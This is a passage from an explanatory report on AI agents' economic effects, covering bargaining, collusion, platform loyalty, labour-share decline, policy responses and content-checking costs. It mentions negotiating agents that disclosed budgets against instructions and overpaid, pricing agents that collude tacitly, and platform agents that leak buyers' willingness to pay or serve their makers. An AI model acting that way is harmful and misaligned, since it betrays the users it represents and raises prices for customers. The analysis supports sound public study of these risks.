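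Toughness isn't always an advantage. In an international competition between negotiating agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that gratitude, positivity and asking questions were associated with reaching deals and gaining more from them, while long conversations were associated with deadlock. Qian and Zhu (2026) found that language models made more cautious, concessionary offers in bargaining games than 216 people did, though the two groups created about the same total surplus. How hard a model bargains seems to depend on its training as well as its intelligence, so a principal might do better with a model trained to negotiate than with the most capable general one.

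The clearest errors have come at the last step, payment. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with under 3% for the stronger models. Most of these errors happened when the budget was low, so they would hurt poorer users most. Ordinary software that refuses any payment above a limit would prevent them.

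But a spending limit would not stop an agent from conceding too much within the budget. Several models revealed their budgets despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and some then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with ample budgets also settled sooner and got discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than buyers with the tightest budgets did.

### When sellers' agents stop competing

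A buyer's best protection against a high price is usually another seller. That protection is weaker under tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects its rivals to match a price cut at once.

Suppose that two sellers each pay $60 per item, and 100 customers a day will each pay up to $100 for one. If both sellers charge $100, each sells 50 items and earns $2,000 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $99 takes all 100 customers and earns $3,900 a day, $1,900 more. If the rival needs a week to react, the cut brings in an extra $13,300 before a price war begins. If the rival's pricing agent reacts within a minute, the cut brings in little more than an extra $1. Neither seller then has a reason to cut its price, so customers keep paying $100.

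Pairs of agents have already colluded in experiments, as Bansal and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. In the best-known real case, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a shared supplier that made coordination easier because many landlords used its software to set rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not feed its models competitors' current private data or train them on active leases (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, 2026). Those terms restrict shared information, but tacit collusion requires only public prices. It is also hard to prosecute because competition law mostly targets agreements.

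Agents could also make collusion harder. Rivals can match a public price within a minute, but they cannot see a discount that a buyer's agent negotiates in private, so a seller can drop its price to $90 for that customer without starting a price war. Collusion is therefore a bigger danger where sellers post prices publicly, as fuel stations and airlines do, or where one company's software sets prices for several competitors.

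### When buyers' agents all leave at once

Many buyers' agents might also switch sellers at the same time, and this hyperswitching could ruin even a profitable company. Take a phone company with a million customers who each pay $10 a month. It has fixed costs of $6 million a month and spends another $3 on each customer, so it makes a monthly profit of $1 million. If a fifth of its customers switch to a rival to save 50 cents, its revenue falls to $8 million but its costs fall only to $8.4 million. Over a year, the company could cut its fixed costs or match the rival's price, but it may not manage either overnight, and its remaining customers could lose their service. A bank would be in even more danger because it cannot quickly turn its loans into cash.

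Mass switching is still a prediction. It requires agents that watch prices constantly, have permission to move their users' accounts and respond to the same signal in the same way. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* fell far short of this, and most contacted a handful of businesses and took the first proposal. Concentration among AI companies would make mass switching more likely, because an update to one model could redirect a large share of all buyers on the same day. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold 84% of AI agents, according to PPC Land's report on a July 2026 opinion from the French competition authority.

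The ability to leave quickly is also one of the main benefits that agents offer consumers. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could make switching easier and help users complain or leave together. A company has a strong reason to treat its customers well if it knows they can leave quickly. Notice periods would slow a run but also weaken this incentive, so the case for them is strongest in industries such as banking, where a sudden exit harms people who had no part in it.

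### Agents with two loyalties

An agent can be an excellent negotiator and still work partly for someone other than its user. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents from agent advocates. A platform agent belongs to a company that has its own stake in what the user does, such as a search company that sells advertising. An agent advocate serves only its user. It might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform could watch or redirect it.

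A commission can leave the buyer worse off even when the agent bargains well. In the earlier example, the buyer values a good at $100 and the seller's cost is $60. If the agent's maker charges the seller $8 per sale, the seller's cost is effectively $68, which leaves a surplus of $32. Two equally matched agents split it at a price of $84, so the buyer and seller each gain $16 and the maker gets $8. The buyer loses $4 because of the commission, the same amount as with the weak agent.

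Leaked information could cost the buyer far more. If the agent's maker tells the seller that the buyer would pay $100, the seller can ask for $99 and take nearly all of the buyer's $20 gain. Colville warns that a dominant provider of agents could enable this kind of surveillance pricing, where sellers use personal data to charge each customer the most they will pay.

Shoppers would have trouble detecting that they were charged different prices for the same item, because each sees only one price. Manchon and his co-authors describe a test from December 2025, in which Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. A dozen eggs from one shop in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart replied that its price tests were random and used no personal data, and it ended them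 within two weeks.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default. The big platforms already have the users, the data to train agents on, and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover. They can also buy up or undercut smaller rivals. According to Colville's summary, *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, lists 29 Google products around the company's Gemini assistant, including Android, Gmail, Maps and Flights. The fear is that whoever controls the main agent could do what a dominant marketplace can, charging merchants excessive commissions and favouring those who pay, but across everything a person buys.

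Memory would make such a position hard to challenge. An agent that has worked for somebody for years knows their tastes, habits and finances, and a new one would have to learn them from scratch. People might find it very hard to switch agents, even if their agent makes it easy to switch phone companies.

Platform agents may not take over completely. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best, so a small company can build a capable advocate. Colville accepts that competition would restrain abuse if users could change agents easily. Funding is a harder problem, because a platform can give its agent away and live on commissions, while an advocate has to charge its users. If the free agent's deals are each $4 worse for the user, an advocate at $100 a month is worth buying only for somebody who makes more than 25 deals a month. People who make fewer deals would rationally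 choose the agent with divided loyalties, and they would often be the people with less money.

To make advocates viable, Kapoor and colleagues propose broad public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting rivals out. Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, sets a lower minimum by requiring agents either to serve their users or to make clear that they serve a corporation. Disclosure would be cheap, but it would not tell users how much the divided loyalty cost them, and the participants in *Project Deal* could not work out a similar loss for themselves.

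### What interoperability rules can change

Interoperability rules require a dominant company to let other companies' software work with its own. An independent agent needs this access both on the user's device and on the websites where it shops.

The main test for devices is in the European Union, where the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to give rivals the same access to an operating system's features as their own services get. According to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, the European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI on Google's Android, and in April it set out draft measures that would require Google to open Android's access points to rival assistants on equally effective terms and free of charge. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* identifies other duties that could help, including letting users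 uninstall a pre-installed agent and, in some cases, showing them a choice of agents.

Critics object that openness reduces security. Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) argue in *The DMA Compliance Trap* that the Commission's approach is regulating AI "into insecurity". An assistant needs deep access to a phone to be useful, and a thief could exploit the same access. This is a reason to check which agents get access, but it doesn't justify reserving access for the phone's maker.

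AI agents' access to websites is in dispute in the American courts. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser that can shop on Amazon for its user, and a federal judge blocked it. On 4 August 2026 an appeals court lifted the block, reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The case continues. Pattison and colleagues defend a similar principle, that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent in their place. In return, agents would identify themselves, and platforms could still restrict them to prevent concrete harms such as fraud or overload. Some platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

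With both kinds of access, a small company's agent could compete with a platform's own, and users could compare shops that don't want to be compared. If users could also move their agent's memory to a new agent, switching would be much easier. The French Autorité de la concurrence encourages this by recommending portability.

Access would not make any agent loyal, because an independent company can sell its recommendations too. A legal duty of loyalty, like the one a human agent already owes a principal, would address that more directly. Access also would not make a weak negotiator stronger or create a second seller where there is only one. It might increase the risk of mass switching, because it would remove some of the friction that now keeps customers where they are.

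### The case for bargaining everywhere

The optimistic case starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides keep to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that these costs explain much of how economies are organised, including why companies do some things themselves and buy others. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce these costs dramatically. The gains should be largest where the stakes are high, the options are many, and one side has much more experience than the other. A family may buy a home once in a decade from somebody who sells homes every week. An agent could use data from millions of past sales to give the family the knowledge of a frequent trader, and it could read every survey and listing.

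Having agents buy, sell and bargain for people would reduce inequality as well as effort, because rich people can already hire brokers and lawyers. Agents could also help people discover what they want. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent pointing out to a home-buyer that they keep choosing houses near parks, though they have never listed parks as a priority.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, extends the argument beyond shopping to externalities. These are the effects that one person's actions have on others who had no say in them, such as noise and pollution. Coase held that if bargaining were easy, the people affected could settle these matters among themselves. Because it is difficult, governments impose uniform rules that ignore how much each person cares. Agents that know their users' preferences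 could negotiate millions of small agreements instead.

In one of Krier's examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter, and each truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. The price falls to zero for a neighbour on the way to hospital to give birth. In another example, an insurer's agent offers a lower premium to a customer who agrees to buy less sugar, so there is no need for a sugar tax on everyone.

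The boldest claim is that agents could help people who are individually weak to bargain together. Suppose that a factory would gain $1 million from extra emissions, which would do $150 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $1.5 million in all. Stopping the emissions is worth $500,000 more than allowing them. But if the residents have to buy the factory off, they must pay at least $100 each, so they won't gain from a deal if organising costs more than $50 each. Agents could organise them almost for free. In Krier's account, thousands of residents' agents instantly form a coalition and name a single price, like a union that lasts only as long as its members need it.

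Who pays still depends on who held the rights at the start. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory cannot afford the price they would ask to give it up, so they get clean air for free. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents might pay it $1.25 million to stop, or $125 each. The air is equally clean in both cases, but the residents are poorer in the second. Better bargaining does not settle who should have the right, so if a society distributes rights unfairly, the results would still be unfair even though the deals are efficient.

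When residents bargain as a group and have to pay, each one's agent can serve its user best by understating the harm and leaving the cost to the neighbours. Any resident can also hold out for more when the group is to receive money. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could join a bargaining club. Each would privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into one offer that pays everyone the same price. Krier argues that exaggerating would be pointless, since it could prevent the deal and would not increase anyone's payment.

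That isn't true of everyone if the developer needs unanimous consent. If nine owners would accept $10,000 and a tenth wants $30,000, the common price has to be $30,000. If the developer can afford $40,000 each, the tenth owner gains by asking for $40,000 instead. Krier's further safeguard, a charge that rises with the price an owner claims, would discourage this, but some authority would have to collect it.

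Wealth is also a problem, because prices reflect what people can pay as well as how much they care. A rich street could set a higher price for trucks than a poor one, and the trucks would go through the poor one. Krier proposes that agents switch to equal votes for questions about a community's values and use money for commercial matters such as delivery routes. But the two are hard to separate, because a delivery route also affects which children breathe the fumes.

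Making transactions easier can also defeat their purpose. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of the job market, where applying has become so easy that many companies report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Each applicant gains by sending more, but employers then struggle to find the people who really want the job. An employer could charge a small fee or limit each person to a few applications. Either would restore some of the friction that agents had removed, though a fee would be hardest on applicants with the least money.

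## How agents could shift income from workers to owners

A weak agent may cost a shopper a few dollars per purchase. Most adults have more at stake in the labour market, where agents may compete with them for work instead of acting for them. When a company gives agents work that employees used to do, the savings can go to its shareholders, to the agents' makers, or to customers through lower prices. In every case, the workers lose income unless they find other work that pays as well.

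The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest is income from capital, such as profits, interest and rent. Many more people have a job than own much capital, so a falling labour share tends to widen the gap between rich and poor.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Much of the research on automation uses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which companies give each task to people or machines, depending on which is cheaper. As *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) summarises, the labour share falls when machines take over tasks that people used to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. It rises with what they call reinstatement, when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, as when the web created a need for web designers.

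Suppose an economy has ten tasks and always spends the same amount on each. If people do six and machines do four, the labour share is 60%. If agents take over one of the six, it drops to 50%. If two new tasks then appear and people do both, people do seven of twelve tasks and the share recovers to 58%. In this example, it takes more than two new tasks to make up for the one people lost.

Automation also has a productivity effect. When machines do a task more cheaply than people can, companies and customers have more money to spend, and they spend some of it on tasks that people still do. For instance, a bank that saves money by automating routine queries might hire more mortgage advisers.

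Displacement was stronger with industrial robots. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In a city of 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them in work, that would mean 60 more robots and about 200 fewer jobs. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo later attributed a material share of American wage inequality to displacement.

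Over longer periods, reinstatement has created a great deal of new work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites census research by David Autor and colleagues, which found that about 60% of Americans at work in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals, the figure was 74%. But new work arrives slowly and unevenly. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of American labour in 2000, while those added over the next 18 years accounted for only 9.9% in 2018. A new occupation may take decades to employ many people, even though a company can hand a task to an agent in an afternoon.

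### When a smaller share is still more money

A lower labour share does not necessarily make workers poorer. If output is 100 and the labour share is 60%, workers receive 60 and owners 40. If automation cuts the labour share to 50%, output must reach 120 for workers to still receive 60. If output rises to 130, workers and owners each receive 65, which is about 8% more than before for workers and over 60% more for owners. Inequality has then grown even though both groups have gained.

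The growth needed to maintain total pay rises quickly as the labour share falls. If output starts at 100 and total pay at 60, output would have to reach 150 to maintain that pay at a labour share of 40%, and 600 at a share of 10%. The effect on pay also depends on how fast the share falls. American business output has grown by about 2.7% a year since late 2019, and at that rate it takes about seven years to get from 100 to 120. If the labour share fell from 60% to 50% over those seven years, total pay would therefore be about the same at the end as at the start.

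Total pay can also hide large differences between workers. If total pay rises from 60 to 65 but a fifth of workers lose their jobs, average pay rises by 35% for those who keep their jobs, while those who lose them earn nothing.

How far labour's share of income falls depends on how well agents can replace people. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation raises wages as long as people and AI complement each other, although a growing part of income goes to capital, but wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) varies the number of new tasks instead. Its labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. These results depend on the models' assumptions, and nobody yet knows which assumptions fit agents.

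Automation is worst for workers when it saves little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so technologies" when they are just cheap enough to replace people but hardly raise output. If an agent costs 2% less than the clerk it replaces, the clerk loses a whole wage and the economy gains almost nothing. An agent that costs 90% less frees far more money to spend on other work. Mediocre agents may therefore hurt workers as a group more than excellent ones would, as long as there are still tasks that people do better.

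### American pay and jobs in 2026

The labour share in American non-farm businesses was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits across the whole economy were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

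Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly compensation rose by 0.7% after inflation. Workers gained slightly while their share shrank, as in the example where output reaches 130. But the gain is fragile. In the year to the previous quarter, hourly compensation fell by 0.1% after inflation, while the profit that non-financial companies made on each unit of output rose by 17.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

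None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The labour share has been declining around the world since the early 1980s, long before AI agents were available, and economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing market power of large companies.

The employment figures look healthier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported 165,000 new jobs in October and an unemployment rate of 4.1%. Professional and business services, which involves a lot of the office work that AI does best, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that total employment fell by 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment also fell, to 4.0%. The monthly survey can reliably detect only changes of about 122,000 or more, so it cannot distinguish a fall of 6,000 from no change.

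Unemployment fell partly because about 178,000 people left the workforce, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. One economist Rainey quotes considered the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. But hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and a severe shortage of workers would normally push wages up faster than prices.

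### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can miss a large effect on a small group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for such an effect in records from the payroll company ADP, which covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then compared employment by age.

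Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the companies rose by about 6%.

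The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people, not because they fired them, and base salaries hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used the chatbot Claude to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where they mostly used it to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than knowledge that comes from experience.

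They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, the difference for young workers was 18 percentage points. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation had degrees halved it to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Or AI may hurt graduates because it does graduate work, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Employment in exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but it had returned to its earlier relative level by November 2022 and has kept falling for more than three years since.

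If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations would shrink, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale explained in an October 2025 article for Brookings. They found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In later work, the lab still finds only a modest effect, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

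Both findings can be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers would remove only about 0.6% of jobs in the sample, which would barely change the national mix of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of job losses across the economy.

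The direction of the effect on young workers is better established than its size. The effect may be smaller nationally than at ADP's customers, which tend to be big companies with many exposed jobs. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. In a large national survey, the gap was about 2 points, small enough to be due to chance. Research on other data from the United States and Britain has also found less hiring of young people in exposed work, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford.

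### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month among over 160 million workers. In October 2026, companies attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry have been most affected.

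CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman's report, points out that the count includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI. A company may name AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, or avoid naming it because the public dislikes it. The count also leaves out people who were never hired. Most of the effect in the ADP data came from reduced hiring, so the count could stay low for years while entry-level jobs disappear.

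Goldman also estimates that construction has 319,000 more jobs than its normal trend because of data centres. These jobs don't cancel out the layoffs. They require different skills and are often in different places, so a laid-off designer in New York is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas. The construction jobs may also end when the buildings are finished.

Losing a job can do lasting damage. Goldman found that workers who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). So AI may harm the young mainly by keeping them out of work and older people mainly after they are laid off. Goldman expects companies to keep hiring and firing few people for another year, and regards a larger wave of layoffs as delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026,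 *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

### From assistants to agents

Most of this evidence concerns chat assistants. The Yale lab's first study ended in the summer of 2025, when agents could do little paid work without help. The ADP data run to June 2026 but do not record which companies used agents, and the measures of exposure come from ratings of a GPT-4-era model and from people's use of Claude.

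Agents have become much better at freelance work since 2025. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A study of freelancers' incomes in 2025 would therefore be a poor guide to 2027, because it would have measured competition from much weaker agents.

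Still, the effect on employment will probably lag well behind the test scores. A freelance project comes with a brief and a finished product to compare, while an employee often has to work out what needs doing. At a success rate of 41%, somebody also has to check every result. Companies are slow to adopt new tools, and by Goldman's measure only about a quarter of American companies use AI.

There is hopeful evidence that AI assistants can narrow productivity gaps between workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.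 The assistant was trained on earlier conversations, so its suggestions could spread good workers' methods to new ones. Experiments on writing and programming have also found larger gains for less experienced or less skilled workers.

Sharp and colleagues doubt that this effect would last if companies switched to what they call agentic capital, agents that run whole business processes. An assistant narrows the gap in output between two people who both keep their jobs. Say that a novice resolves 20 queries a day and an expert 30. With an assistant, the novice resolves 27 and the expert 31, so the novice is almost as valuable to the company. If an agent instead resolves 80% of all queries by itself, the company needs people only for the hardest 20%. It will want experts for those, so it no longer needs the novice.

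An assistant that makes workers more productive doesn't guarantee their jobs. If each worker resolves 15% more queries and the number of queries stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer workers. It will keep them all only if better or cheaper service brings in more customers. An assistant can therefore help less skilled workers catch up with their colleagues while companies hire fewer beginners.

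Pay also depends on which tasks agents take over. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson that treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. If agents take over a lawyer's routine paperwork, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and those who can may earn more. If agents take over the legal reasoning and leave the paperwork, more people can do the job and pay falls. Salaries have changed little so far, perhaps because these effects cancel out or because employers are slow to change pay.

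Cutting entry-level jobs could eventually cause a shortage of experts. Junior staff learn by doing simple work, but a company that trains them may lose them to a competitor. Each company can save money by using agents for the simple work and hiring experts trained elsewhere. If most companies do this, few people will get the experience they need to become experts. No single company would cause the shortage or be able to prevent it.

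### Who would get the owners' share

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents could speed up the shift of income from labour to capital. Whether that income would go to a few people depends partly on competition. If an agent can do a $50 job at a cost of $10, a monopolist could charge nearly $50 and make a profit of almost $40. If many companies offered similar agents, the price would fall towards $10 and customers would keep most of the difference. The worker loses the $50 job either way, but with competition the cost of living also falls. Concentration among agent providers makes the monopoly outcome more likely, while the rapid fall in AI prices points to the competitive one.

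Even if competition left every maker of agents only breaking even, owners of the things agents need would profit, because cheap agents make inputs such as chips, electricity, land for data centres and private data more valuable. Workers with skills that agents need but cannot supply would also profit, which is the main reason to expect wages to hold up in some occupations. Owners would not keep all of capital's income, because part of it goes to replacing equipment, and AI chips go out of date within a few years.

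How much a fall in the labour share increases inequality depends on who owns capital. Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 30% of all pay and 80% of all capital income. In the earlier example, output rises from 100 to 130 while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. The table shows each group's income before these changes, after them, and after them with a policy that takes 20% of capital income and divides it equally among all households.

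| | Total output | Richest tenth | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After automation | 130 | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| After automation, with 20% of capital income shared equally | 130 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

Without the policy, everyone gains, but the richest tenth's share of the total rises from 50% to 55%. With it, the richest tenth and the rest are both still better off than before automation, and the richest tenth's share falls to 48%. A rate of about 14% would keep that share at 50%.

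A government could collect the 20% as a tax. The usual objection is that taxing capital discourages investment, so output would not reach 130. The loss of output would have to be large to defeat the tax's purpose. If the tax held output down to 120 at the same labour share, people outside the richest tenth would together receive 62.4, more than the 58.5 they would get without it. Tax avoidance is a more practical problem, because a company can move its profits to another country more easily than a worker can relocate.

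Some proposals would tax agents or robots directly. This would require a legal definition of an agent, and companies could relabel their software to avoid the tax. The tax would also discourage all automation, including the kind that saves the most. A simpler change would be to stop taxing labor more heavily than machines. If a clerk earns $50,000 and the payroll tax is 10%, the employer pays $55,000 and will prefer an agent that costs $52,000, even though the clerk is cheaper before tax. Taxing both equally would prevent that replacement, but it would do little to prevent replacement by an agent that costs $5,000.

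Instead of taxing capital income, a government could own a fifth of all capital through a public fund and pay every household an equal dividend. Alaska does something similar with part of its oil revenue. In the example, the result would be the same as with the tax. Acquiring the shares would be difficult, because the government would have to buy them, probably with taxes, or demand them in return for subsidies or land. The public would benefit more if the government bought them before agents became very profitable, since a later purchase would pay the existing owners for most of the rise in price. A large fund would also make the government a part-owner of companies it is supposed to regulate.

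Transfers such as a basic income could replace lost wages quickly, but would not replace everything a job provides. They also leave people dependent on continued political support, which may weaken once the economy no longer needs their work. Transfers become harder to fund if governments keep relying on wage taxes. With a 30% tax on wages and a 15% tax on capital income, revenue in the example falls from 24% of output to 22.5%, while more people need help.

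National policies would also miss many of the people affected. If an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with agents, workers in the Philippines lose their wages, while most of the extra profit goes to the United States. A US tax on that profit would pay for transfers to Americans, and the Philippine government would have to support its unemployed workers with less revenue.

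## The marketplace of ideas when content is cheap to make and costly to check

A society has to debate capital taxes, public funds and basic incomes before it can choose between them. According to the theory of the marketplace of ideas, the better view tends to win if such debates are open. AI agents challenge this theory because they can write a plausible argument at almost no cost, while checking whether it is sound still takes time and money.

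### From Mill to the market

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of open debate in *On Liberty* (1859). If the authorities silence a true opinion, everybody loses the chance to correct a mistake. A partly true opinion can supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is false, people who never have to defend their beliefs forget the reasons for them.

The comparison with a market came from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, a 1919 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Russian immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He was more sceptical than Mill, who expected debate to help people discover truths that exist whether or not anybody believes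 them. Holmes offered competition only as the best test available.

The theory depends on speech taking some effort or risk. The defendants in the *Abrams* case had to print their leaflets and risk prison for them, which limited how many they could produce and showed that they meant what they wrote. Listeners also need time to compare views. Justice Louis Brandeis made this explicit in *Whitney v. California* (1927), arguing that the remedy for bad speech is more speech if there is time for discussion to expose the falsehood. Finally, listeners need ways to detect falsehood, such as witnesses, public records or a rival newspaper.

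Critics have long argued that real debates never fully met these conditions. Mill himself called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. In *Access to the Press* (1967), the American legal scholar Jerome Barron objected that a few owners of newspapers and broadcasters decided which ideas reached the public. Stanley Ingber's *The Marketplace of Ideas: A Legitimizing Myth* (1984) argued that listeners judge new ideas by the beliefs they already hold and so favour established views. Alvin Goldman and James Cox's *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996) pointed out that economic theory gives no general reason to expect a free market in ideas to produce the most truth, because markets supply what customers want and some customers prefer entertainment or reassurance to truth.

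Debate did not work well before agents, so the more defensible claim is that the conditions held to some degree and agents could weaken them. Agents may help with part of Barron's complaint, because people who write badly, or in a second language, can now make their case in fluent prose. But finding an audience is as hard as ever, and perhaps harder.

### Why a cheaper check may not be enough

The checking cost of a piece of content is the time and money needed to find out whether it is true, relevant or from a real person. Suppose an article used to cost $100 to write and $50 to check, and agents cut these costs to 10 cents and $5. Checking an article becomes ten times cheaper, but someone who checks every article goes from spending half as much as the writers to spending 50 times as much as they do.

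Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a case from January 2024, when an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The recording cost next to nothing to make, but tracing it took an investigation across several states. Anyone rebutting a false story has to find its variants, trace their origins, write a reply and get it through the same crowded channels before the story does its damage. Honest content adds to the work too, because nobody knows it is honest until someone checks it.

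When more content arrives than people can check, they check a smaller share of it or use cruder signals. Platforms rank posts by engagement, watch time, how fast they spread and how many accounts repeat them. All of these are easier to fake than accuracy, especially with coordinated fake personas. Editors may rely on an author's name or employer, which is harder to fake but favours people who are already well known. An unknown writer with a correct but unpopular idea, whom Mill particularly wanted to protect, then has the most to lose.

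Careful writers may also lose part of their reward. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they won't pay the full price for a good one, and owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if readers can't tell research from fluent fabrication, they will distrust both, and fewer people will bother to do the research.

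However, the severity of the problem depends on the total effort of checking, not on the gap between the effort of making an item and the effort of checking it. That total is the number of items multiplied by the effort of checking each one. If agents cut the effort per check to a tenth and the number of items grows tenfold, the total stays the same, however easy the items are to make. The theory is threatened only where volume grows faster than checking gets easier.

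### What a filter lets through

A hypothetical magazine used to receive 1,000 articles a month from human authors and now receives another 9,000 from agents. Its filter passes 95% of the human articles and only 10% of the agents' articles. That lets through 950 human articles and 900 from agents, so agents wrote 49% of the articles that pass. If the editors have time to read 500 articles a month carefully, a human author's chance of a careful reading falls from 50% to 26%.

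Suppose the editors make the filter stricter, so that it passes 2% of the machine-made articles and 80% of the human ones. Only 180 of the 980 articles that pass are now machine-made, or 18%, but the magazine turns away 200 human authors a month instead of 50. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that filters in general face this trade-off, since aggressive ones reject legitimate people and permissive ones let through large volumes of unwanted content. If agents send 90,000 articles, the original filter passes 9,000 of them, and nine in ten of the articles that pass are machine-made.

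Senders can also keep trying until an article passes. If an article costs 10 cents to generate and one in ten passes, the sender spends $1 for each one that passes, which is still a hundredth of what a human author would have spent.

The example assumes that the magazine doesn't want machine-made articles. Many editors would gladly publish a good article even if a machine wrote it, and a filter for accuracy would help them more than a filter for origin. If an accuracy filter worked well, senders could get past it only by sending accurate articles.

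### How much of the web is machine-made

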